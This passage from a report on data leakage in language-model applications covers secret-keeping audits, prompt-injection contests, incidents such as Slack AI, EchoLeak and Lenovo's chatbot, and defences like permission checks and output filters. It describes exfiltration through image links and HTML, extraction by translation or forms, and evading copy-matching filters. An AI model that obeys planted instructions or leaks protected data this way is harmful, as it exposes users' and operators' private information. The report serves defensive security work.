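The 50 models that kept the secret include many of the newest and strongest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. But newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5 kept the secret, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not systematically repeat attempts, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also do not claim that the 50 are secure, because a model that resisted every technique in the audit might still fail against another.

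### Why the counts don't rank techniques

Testing of each model stopped after its first disclosure, so later techniques were tried only on models that had resisted earlier ones. The number of disclosures a technique produced therefore depends on when it was tried as well as on how well it works.

Suppose a tester has 100 models and two techniques. Translation would work on 60 of the models, and a form would work on 80, including 55 of those 60. The tester tries one technique on every model, then tries the other on the models where the first failed.

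| Order | Credited to translation | Credited to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Translation first | 60 | 25 |
| Form first | 5 | 80 |

In both rows, the tester extracts 85 secrets from the same models with the same techniques, but translation looks more than twice as effective in one row and almost useless in the other.

In the NEVAN audit, the agent first asked for a French translation, which obtained 116 secrets. French accounts for 119 of the 170 disclosures involving another language, but that doesn't show that it works better than Korean or Turkish, which the agent tried on a smaller and more resistant group. The 24 disclosures through forms and tool calls could likewise understate how many models would have failed if the agent had started with those formats. Paired tests of system prompts are better for comparing formats because they apply every format to the same protected prompts. To rank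 techniques across the catalogue, a researcher would need to try each one several times on every model, whether or not another had already worked.

### Leaks that an exact match misses

The audit counted a disclosure only when all 16 characters of the secret appeared unchanged in a reply. A model that revealed half the string, or all of it in encoded form, counted as having kept the secret. Exact matching can catch a secret copied into a configuration file, but it misses the disguised forms that some paired tests include. At least 296 models therefore disclosed some or all of the secret.

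Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the 50 models listed as keeping the secret, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recorded a partial leak from it that they did not count. They also found that its pattern of refusals could help an outsider work out the secret, though they present this as a single observed case, not a systematic test.

The audit also lists the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro among the 50. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports that an attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That study looked for information carried by harmless-looking replies, which an exact-match check would not detect. The two results are compatible because the audit and the study define a leak differently.

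### A secret with no meaning

The NEVAN system prompt called the string a secret code but didn't explain what it was for. If the prompt had described the same 16 characters as the password to a customer database, a leak would have been far more serious, and the model might have behaved differently. Safety training may make models more careful with passwords, bank details or medical records than with a random string. If so, the audit overstates the risk to real data.

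The audit could also underestimate leakage in real use, because its prompt contained little except the secret and a firm rule to protect it. A real assistant has to share some of what it reads and withhold the rest, often without such a clear rule. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues propose repeating the audit with credentials, personal data and financial information to find out how much the meaning of the secret affects leakage.

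Contests between people and AI agents have already used more realistic material. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the assistant had to avoid disclosing one patient's medical records to another person.

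Attempts to make the agents leak sensitive or private information succeeded in 17.1% of sessions. The rate was 7.8% when participants addressed the agent directly and 29.8% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read (indirect prompt injection). The agents therefore sometimes leaked realistic records despite their obvious meaning. The contest had no matching sessions with meaningless secrets, so its results can't show whether that meaning made leaks less likely.

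Later contests have concentrated on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 3%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% figure, which is a share of sessions rather than attempts and comes from a contest with different scenarios and goals. Gray Swan has continued to hold such contests, as recently as August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments among their goals.

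## Data leakage in deployed applications

In the contests and audits, each test ended when the secret appeared in a reply and somebody counted the leak. In a deployed application, the reply goes on to a customer's screen, a help-desk record or another program, and the harm depends largely on what the software that receives it does with it.

### One request through a support assistant

Suppose Ana Reyes asks the teapot shop's assistant when her order will arrive. The system prompt already contains private data, including the code KETTLE15 and possibly, against standard security advice, a database password. An assistant that leaks private data in prose will probably mention only one item, since people tend to ask about one thing at a time. A configuration summary has a line for every setting, so one reply could expose both the code and the password.

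The application then searches the order database and adds the results to the model's input. A search by surname might return 12 orders, only one of them Ana's. Searching so broadly is the shop's mistake, regardless of what Ana asked. A prose answer would normally cover only the delivery she mentioned. If she asks for the results as a table, the obvious table has 12 rows, and the model has to work out whose order each one is to leave out the other 11.

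The model now has the instructions, the 12 orders and the conversation in its context, and it can refuse only at this point. Format affects both whether it refuses and how much it writes. A table with a phone column has a cell for a phone number in every row, even though a sentence about a delivery date wouldn't need one.

An output filter then checks the reply, including the private data. Suppose the shop's developer wrote the filter to catch postal addresses and tested it on ordinary sentences, where the house number, street, town and postcode come one after another. A table puts them in separate columns, and JSON puts a label before each one, so the filter may miss the address. Checks that depend on word order or surrounding phrases are likely to fail, but a search for the exact string KETTLE15 would still work.

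Finally, other software reads the reply. The website displays it, the help desk stores a copy, and a program might add the rows to a delivery spreadsheet. When a program processes the rows, there may be no person to notice that 11 of them belong to strangers. Ana could also paste all 12 rows into a spreadsheet in seconds, and deleting the chat wouldn't remove the orders from that spreadsheet or the help desk's records.

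A chat application can leak data just by displaying a reply. Many applications accept replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables, links and images, or in HTML, the language of web pages. To show an image, the application has to request it from the web address given in the reply. If that address contains private text, whoever runs the server receives the text.

### Instructions planted by somebody else

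Slack AI answers employees' questions by searching their company's messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which showed that a message planted in a public channel could make the assistant leak data from a private one. In the demonstration, an employee asked Slack AI for an access key that he had stored in a private channel. The reply included a link whose address contained the key. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the person who planted the message, who had no access to the private channel. PromptArmor staged the exchange and did not report any theft of customer data.

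Slack AI had no reason to refuse, because the employee was entitled to see his own key. The key leaked because the reply could also send it to someone else. If Slack AI had displayed only plain text, the employee would have seen an odd message with his key in a web address, and no one else would have received the key unless he copied that address into a browser.

Slack initially told PromptArmor, on 19 August, that its evidence was insufficient because every member of a workspace can search public channels by design. That was true of the planted message, but Slack did not address how the private key could reach an attacker. On 21 August, Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch the day before and had "no evidence at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data. It said an attacker would have needed an account in the same workspace. PromptArmor suspected that an attacker might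 not need one, because Slack AI had started reading uploaded files on 14 August and a file from outside could contain the instructions. PromptArmor did not check this because it had done its testing before the change.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which can read its user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider with no account could send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, the answer could include an image whose address contained confidential details. The employee's software would try to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, without a click.

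A Microsoft output filter removed links to outside websites if they were written in one Markdown notation, but missed another notation that the display software also supported. A second safeguard restricted images to approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from elsewhere. The teapot shop's address filter has the same weakness as the link filter, since it recognises private data only when it is written in one particular way.

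Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything.

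EchoLeak was a demonstration, and similar flaws came earlier, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Copilot in February 2024. Instructions in an email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The user had to click that link, so the claim that EchoLeak was first is better limited to leaks that need no click. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw from February in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

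Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that the same pattern had appeared in "a dozen different products" by June 2025. He attributes it to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way for data to get out. In these cases the data got out through the format of the reply, and Amazon could block that route without changing the model.

Copilot had another such flaw in 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis found that one click could expose emails, meeting details and login confirmation codes. The instructions arrived inside a link to a genuine Microsoft address rather than in the user's own request or a retrieved document. The Next Web reports that the attack chained three bugs and that Microsoft rated it critical in June 2026. Neither account reports that anyone had taken data this way.

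### Requests from the users themselves

The Lenovo exploit used only a message from the user, with nothing planted by a third party. In July 2025, Cybernews, a news site with its own security researchers, tested Lena, the support chatbot on Lenovo's website. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* reports that the researchers sent one message combining an ordinary product question with instructions for formatting the answer. Lena replied in HTML that included malicious code.

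Lenovo's software stored the reply and displayed it without removing the code, so the code could run in the browser of a human support agent who took over the conversation. According to a copy of Cybernews's report in the AI Incident Database, this exposed session cookies, which let a website recognise someone who has already logged in. An outsider with an agent's cookie might be able to enter the support system as that agent.

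The TechRadar article *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* says the researchers obtained active cookies from support agents. If so, they captured real credentials, which goes further than the staged Slack demonstration. They reported the flaw on 22 July. Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August and had protections in place by 18 August.

The cookies were in the agents' browsers and never in the model's context, so instructing the model to keep them secret would have made no difference. Lena wrote text that other software ran as code. If Lenovo had displayed the reply as plain text, the agent would have seen some stray symbols and the cookies would have stayed in the browser.

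A similar weakness in Eurostar's chatbot exposed much less. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security firm Pen Test Partners had got past the chatbot's safeguards, extracted internal system information and inserted HTML into its replies. This is closer to the teapot shop's problem, because a user's own messages drew out information that the operator had kept from users. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that it had never connected the chatbot to customer accounts and that no data had been at risk. It has since fixed the flaws. Pen Test Partners warned that the flaws could have been more serious if Eurostar had later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal information.

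### The 92% figure for custom GPTs

These cases show how a leak can happen but give little indication of how many applications are vulnerable. A much-cited figure comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that the study found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs would reveal their instructions. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services, then publish in OpenAI's store.

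The researchers started with a random 5% sample of a collection of about 349,000 custom GPTs. Of the 16,717 in the sample, 14,904 were still available. An automated tool sent each available GPT a fixed message asking for its instructions, and the researchers scored each reply 1 for a leak or 0 for no leak.

The published counts record 4,318 leaks across the store's nine categories. They cover about 4,648 GPTs, less than a third of the stated total of 14,904. Most of the missing GPTs belong to two catch-all categories, which had about 10,700 entries between them. The results include only 200 from each: the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random.

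The body of the paper reports a rate of 92.9%, which matches 4,318 out of 4,648. The 92.2% in the abstract may be a misprint. The smaller number of GPTs probably doesn't change the result much, because the rate was between 88.5% and 95.3% in every category. Ogundoyin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of more than 7,000 GPTs that found nearly 90% vulnerable.

The 92.9% result can't show whether the format mattered, because the test message asked for the instructions in a code block and the researchers didn't send a version that asked for prose. Perhaps nearly all of these GPTs would have revealed their instructions in prose too.

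The study also doesn't report how many creators had told their GPTs to keep the instructions private. A recipe assistant that explains how it works counts as vulnerable even if its creator never asked for secrecy. The researchers couldn't see the creators' original instructions, and they don't describe any other way of checking the replies' accuracy. Some GPTs may have made up plausible instructions.

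The creators made these GPTs between November 2023 and January 2024. When the researchers asked some of them which model they used, those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, though a model's account of its own version isn't very reliable. Eight uncustomised OpenAI models passed the same test, but had no creator's instructions to reveal.

A competitor could use leaked instructions to copy the product, and some creators may have put private information in the instructions. Users can also download files uploaded to a custom GPT if its creator has turned on code execution. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend storing sensitive data outside the GPT and retrieving it through a secure connection.

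People outside research extract system prompts from real products. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on GitHub that contain the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including Cursor and Replit. They also cite a 2023 study in which researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable to prompt injection, which in some cases let them steal the hidden prompt. Neither source shows how often a structured format was responsible.

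### Why a low leak rate is little comfort

A developer might fix the worst problems and bring the leak rate down to 5% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a leak on each attempt. For p = 0.05 and n = 100, that is about 99.4%.

| Leak rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
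| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

At a 5% success rate per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. A hundred attempts is not many for a public chatbot, especially if a program sends them.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose 5% is an average over many shops, where the assistant at one shop in 20 always leaks and the rest never do. A person who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen shop still has only a 5% chance of success. Less extreme differences between shops have a smaller effect. If half the shops never leak and the other half leak 10% of the time, the chance after 100 attempts on one shop is about 50%.

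Those differences protect an individual shop but not shops in general. Someone who doesn't care whose data they get could try 100 different shops once each. If each shop independently has a one-in-20 chance of being the kind that always leaks, the chance of finding at least one is again 99.4%. Shops that use the same model may share the same weakness, which would make their results less independent.

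Attackers also adapt, as they did in the contests, so the chance of success may rise with each try. If so, 99.4% could be too low even for a single shop. The simple formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but a forecast for a particular application would need results from repeated attempts on it.

The amount of data in each leak also matters. At a leak rate of 5% per attempt, 100 attempts produce five leaks on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Five leaks expose at most five orders if each is a sentence about one order, but could expose 200 if each is a table of 40. A developer who halved the leak rate but allowed tables ten times as long could therefore expose more records. KETTLE15 is different because the first leak reveals all of it.

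### What incident reports leave out

The published incidents do not show how often structured responses leak private data. Calculating that rate requires the number of leaks and the number of conversations in which a leak could have happened. Public reports describe a few leaks, most of which researchers caused on purpose, and do not give the total number of conversations.

Which leaks get reported also depends on where researchers look and whether companies respond. Pen Test Partners began trying to report the Eurostar flaws in mid-June and, after getting no answer, followed up several times by email and on LinkedIn. Well-known products attract this kind of persistence, but a small shop's assistant could leak information for months without anyone testing it.

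Victims may not notice either. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Slack AI cited the employee's private channel as its source but not the planted message, so he would have had trouble tracing the problem. In the EchoLeak case, the user might have seen only what looked like a broken image. Someone else's order in an ordinary-looking table could be even harder to spot. Slack's and Microsoft's statements that they found no sign of misuse are therefore only as reliable as the records they could search.

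Incident databases repeat these gaps and can add errors. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news coverage of AI incidents. In its *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), the entry for one article classifies the case as a hazard because the article doesn't report an actual breach, while another entry treats the same disclosure as a breach. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) has an AI-generated summary and mentions a risk of malware, which PromptArmor's own account doesn't. Incident counts from such a database therefore depend partly on how journalists described each case.

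The cases also can't replace a paired test. The format clearly affected how data left Slack AI and Copilot, but nobody reported whether those assistants would have refused a plain request for the same data and then supplied it as a table. This question hardly applies to the Lenovo case, since the model didn't have the cookies.

A company could estimate how often leaks occur by checking a random sample of its own conversations, including the tool calls and the records the model retrieved. If reviewers found no leaks in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A company with 10,000 conversations a month could therefore still have up to about 30 leaks a month.

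## Controls for applications that return structured data

A developer can apply controls before the model reads anything, when designing the reply, and after the model has written it. The earliest controls are the strongest because a model can't fill a table with information it never received.

### Keeping secrets out of the system prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the non-profit's list of common security risks, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords, access keys and database connection details belong in systems that the model can't read directly. If the teapot shop's assistant needs to check stock, it can call a tool whose software holds the database password and returns only the number of teapots to the model.

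OWASP considers a prompt leak less serious than the design mistake of relying on the prompt for protection. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns the limit could exploit it if only the chatbot enforces it, but the information is of little use if the bank's payment software rejects transactions over the limit.

The shop can treat KETTLE15 the same way. The simplest choice is to leave the code out of the prompt until Monday, since the assistant has no use for it before then. The shop can also set its checkout to reject the code until Monday, so an early leak would spoil the surprise but cost the shop no money.

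These changes take little work, but some instructions, such as rules about tone or refunds, have to stay in the prompt. OWASP expects determined users to work out many of those rules just by watching how the assistant replies. Firmer confidentiality wording reduced leaks in the tests by Sahu and colleagues, and it is still worth adding for instructions that would be embarrassing but harmless if leaked.

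### Checking permissions before retrieval

Customer records can't stay out of the model's context altogether, because the assistant needs some of them to do its job. The application can still limit which ones it retrieves. Suppose the shop has three customers with the same surname:

| Account | Customer | Order | Delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana Reyes | Blue teapot | 14 Mill Lane |
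| 102 | Luis Reyes | Two mugs | 9 Quay Street |
| 103 | Marta Reyes | Tea strainer | 3 Hill Road |

Ana logs in and asks when her order will arrive. If the application searches by surname, all three rows enter the model's context, and the privacy of Luis and Marta depends on what the model writes. With a permission check, the application takes account number 101 from Ana's login and adds it to the database query, so the database returns only her row. Whether Ana then asks for a sentence, a table or a configuration file, the response can't reveal Luis's address, because it isn't in the conversation. The model could still make up an address for him, but that wouldn't disclose his real one.

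When a tool looks up account records, the account number has to come from the user's login, not from the model. If the model supplies the number as a tool argument, anyone who persuades it to write another user's number will get that user's record. The safest version of the tool has no account argument.

OWASP says that checks like this must be auditable and deterministic, meaning that the same request from the same person always gets the same decision. Language models currently meet neither requirement. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the access its task requires. The shop could have one assistant for product questions, with no connection to the order database, and another that reads a single customer's orders after that customer logs in.

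OWASP supports this advice with reasoning rather than experiments, but the main point hardly needs testing. If the context contains only one record, at most one record can leak, however often the model fails. Cartagena and Teixeira found that software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details reduced leaks on all six models they tested.

The main difficulty with permission checks is keeping track of who may see what. That is easy for orders, which already have an account number, and much harder for a folder of meeting notes that mention twenty clients. Permission checks don't protect private fields inside a record the user may see, such as a staff note about suspected fraud on Ana's order, so the query has to select columns as well as rows. They also would not have prevented the leak in the Slack AI demonstration, because the employee was allowed to see the key.

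### Giving the model a way to decline

Five of the six models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly stopped giving harmful answers once the list of choices included a refusal. A schema for private data should have an equivalent. The shop's reply to a delivery question might look like this:

```
{"status": "declined",
 "reason": "not_authorised",
 "delivery_date": null}
```

The `status` field accepts "answered", "declined" or "needs_person", which passes the conversation to a member of staff. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field, but a developer can allow a field to hold `null`, an empty value. Otherwise, a model that chose "declined" would still have to write a date. OpenAI also suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values, or a set sentence, when the input doesn't fit the task.

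This schema doesn't stop the model from writing "declined" and then giving the date anyway. A stricter schema offers one layout for answers and another, with no field for data, for declining. Both OpenAI and Anthropic support such alternatives. With the simpler schema, the shop's software should delete the data fields unless the status is "answered".

The order of the fields may matter too. OpenAI's service writes them in the order of the schema, and Anthropic's does so for required fields, so a developer who puts `status` first makes the model choose whether to answer before it writes any private data. It isn't known whether this reduces leaks. Fan's results on math problems suggest that weaker models do better when they can reason before filling in a form, and a model that has to fill in `status` first can't reason earlier in the reply. Anthropic's grammar doesn't apply to the separate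 thinking that some models do before they answer, so those models can still consider the request first. Adding a schema field for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal from Anthropic's service, and the company recommends a field for a short explanation instead.

A schema can also limit how much a single reply reveals. OpenAI lets developers set a maximum number of items in a list, so a delivery reply could be limited to one order. Anthropic doesn't support that setting, so an application built on its models has to count the items itself.

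The schema should not contain private data either. Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from messages and without the same protections for health information. It tells customers to keep such information out of field names and lists of permitted values. A clinic that used its patients' names as a list of permitted values would break that rule regardless of what the model wrote.

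### Handling refusals from the provider

The `status` field is the application's own way to decline. The companies that run the models also have their own signals for refusals and blocked replies:

| Provider | How the refusal or block appears | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text in a separate `refusal` field | May not match the schema |
| Anthropic | A stop reason of "refusal" | May be empty, partial or outside the schema |
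| Google | A finish reason such as "safety" or "blocklist" | Empty if a filter blocks a streamed reply |

Google lets developers supply a schema for the output of its Gemini models. Google Cloud lists the reasons a response can stop, called finish reasons, and they include sensitive personal information and malformed tool calls.

None of these signals reliably covers a shop's discount code. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories its safety classifiers report: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests for the model's internal reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. A refusal to reveal KETTLE15 fits none of them. It would probably arrive as ordinary text in whichever schema field can hold it, so the application needs its own way to decline. Google's blocklist comes closest because a developer could add the code to it.

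Software should check whether the provider has marked the reply as a refusal before it reads any data. Anthropic sends a refusal with the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only for errors would treat the refusal as an answer. Software should then check whether the reply stopped early because it reached a length limit or a content filter, since the JSON may be incomplete in either case. Anthropic says to discard any partial output that precedes a refusal.

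The application also has to tell the customer something when the model refuses. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that a refusal comes without a message for the user. Some newer models add an explanation that developers can display, but software shouldn't depend on its wording, which may change. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users reported that the refusal field had stayed empty when a model declined. This is weak evidence, but it's a reason to test the signal rather than assume it works.

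Automatic retries can undo a refusal. Many programs resend a request when the reply doesn't match the schema, and refusals often don't match it. Each retry gives the model another chance to answer, so the program should retry when a reply is too long but accept a refusal as final.

Anthropic offers a feature that can send a request to another Claude model if a safety classifier declines it. Later requests in that conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. This makes sense for harmless requests that the classifier has misjudged, but a company that tested its confidentiality rules only on the first model would be relying on a model it had never tested.

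### Checking the finished reply

A filter that scans raw text can miss an address that a table has split into columns. The remedy is to parse the reply first, which means turning it from text back into separate values, and to put those values into a standard form. For the shop, the check could work like this:

1. The software parses the JSON and rejects anything that it can't parse.
2. It deletes every field that isn't on an approved list, which for a delivery question might contain only the status, the reason and the delivery date.
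3. It standardises capital letters, spacing and alternative forms of the same character.
4. It joins related values, so that "9", "Quay Street" and the name of the town become a single address.
5. It searches the result for known secrets and for personal data that doesn't belong to the customer.

The approved list protects more than the search because it doesn't need to recognise the secret. It removes a phone number in a field called `phone` whether or not the software knows whose number it is. OpenAI and Anthropic both require schemas that forbid extra fields, but a free-text field called `note` could still hold KETTLE15. Dates, numbers and fixed choices leave much less room for a secret. It is safer still if the model returns only the name of the field to display and the shop's software copies the value from Ana's record.

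A check that requires an exact match can reject a correct reply, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of fixed choices. A model might write "In Transit" where the list has "In transit". Anthropic also warns users of its Java software that when a reply fails to convert, the error message includes the reply. An application that logs the error would therefore keep a copy of the data it had just withheld.

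The same checks have to cover tool arguments, links and image addresses, since data can leave through any of them. They also have to finish before the customer sees the reply. Many applications stream replies, displaying each part as the model writes it, and OpenAI's guide describes showing JSON fields one by one. If a filter runs only at the end, the customer may already have read the leaked data. The shop has to wait for the full reply or check each field before displaying it, and either way the assistant feels slower.

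### How well filters work

The best-known test of an output filter, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023). The filter returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped all the paper's original attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Vicuna-13B, because those attacks relied on word-for-word copying.

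The researchers then asked three other models to alter their output in reversible ways. They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. The table shows the average across three sets of prompts.

| Model | Original attacks, no filter | Altered output, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

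The filter worked almost perfectly on the smallest model, which couldn't follow the instructions for altering its output, but failed most of the time on the largest. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded that filters would protect less as models improved. Three models from three families are weak evidence for a trend, but it is plausible that models better at following such instructions would get past a filter more often.

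More recent figures look far better for filters. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of attack on Llama-3, Falcon-3, Gemma-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, using three collections of system prompts. Their filter substituted a stock refusal for any reply that contained the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it. The attacks succeeded 29% to 99% of the time without a defence, and the filter cut that to 5% or less in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, attack and collection. The other five rates ranged from 7% to 32%, and all involved a collection of very short prompts, which may give a filter too little text to match.

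The two studies are compatible. Das and colleagues designed their attacks to obtain exact copies, which is what the filter looks for, and didn't adapt them once the filter was in place. Their results therefore match the first half of the 2023 experiment, in which the filter also stopped exact copies. Das and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only when the whole reply closely resembled the whole prompt, so a reply that revealed one line, such as a discount code, might not have counted.

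Filters showed one clear advantage over instructions in the 2025 results, because a filter works the same way whether or not the model follows instructions. On Gemma-2, success rates were still 19% to 68% with warnings before and after the system prompt, compared with 0% to 21% with the filter.

A filter that looks for runs of copied words can miss secrets leaked in structured formats. The shop's prompt might include an instruction to keep the code KETTLE15 secret until Monday, while the leaked configuration summary contains only `promotions: KETTLE15`, which shares one word with that instruction. A search for the code itself would catch this leak, so the shop should list its short secrets separately instead of relying on overlap with the prompt.

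Some leaks contain no copied text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's answers. Given 64 answers from Llama-2-7B Chat, it recovered 21% of prompts exactly and usually came close to the meaning of the rest. The answers were normal replies to normal requests, so there would have been no reason for a filter to block them. The method can recover only what affects the answers, such as the assistant's role and rules, so it could not reconstruct a random password that never affects them.

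An output classifier, a model that judges whether a reply is safe to deliver, might catch paraphrases that a word search would miss. Published tests of how well classifiers protect an application's own secrets on 2026 models are hard to find. Anthropic's classifiers screen for harmful content. The company reports low volumes of false alarms in three of the five categories it names, but doesn't give the rates.

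### The cost of false alarms

When leaks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate replies. Suppose an application sends 50,000 legitimate replies and 20 real leaks a day. If the filter catches 18 of the leaks, it also blocks 500 legitimate replies, so only about 3.5% of its 518 alarms are real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take staff 43 hours of work a day, and they would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

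Adding filters blocks more legitimate replies. Three filters that each independently block 1% of legitimate replies would together block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is 1,485 replies a day.

Many false alarms come from filters that don't check who is asking. A general filter for personal data will flag Ana's own address when she asks where her teapot is going. If the filter compares the address with her record first, it can let her see it and still block Luis's. The application can also remove only the suspicious field and deliver the rest of the reply, so that a mistake deprives the customer of one detail instead of the whole answer. If earlier controls have let the model read only Ana's record, the shop can use a more lenient filter, because there is much less to catch.

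### Testing an application with planted secrets

A developer can find out whether format matters in an application by running a paired test on a copy that contains only invented data.

The first step is to plant harmless secrets, such as discount codes that give no discount. Each is a unique random string, with one in the system prompt, one in another customer's record, and one in an uploaded file. If a string appears in a reply, the developer knows where it came from. The winners of the SaTML contest planted decoys to mislead attackers, and a planted string in the live application can also alert the developer to a leak.

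The tester then writes a set of requests that the assistant should decline and runs each one several times in plain language and in every format the application supports. The tester searches the replies, tool arguments, links and logs for the planted strings before and after the output filter, to see whether the model withheld a string or the filter caught it.

The informative requests are those that leak in one form but not the other. Suppose 12 requests leak only in the structured form and 2 leak only in plain language. If format made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to leak in either form, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. A split of 8 to 6 would be no evidence of an effect of format.

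The test also needs legitimate requests in the same formats, such as Ana asking for her own order as a table. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 legitimate replies with none blocked.

Some of the planted data should look like real records instead of random strings. Someone should also read a sample of the replies that appear clean, in case they contain altered copies of the planted data. The developer should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the schema, and run it separately on any fallback model that might take over a conversation.
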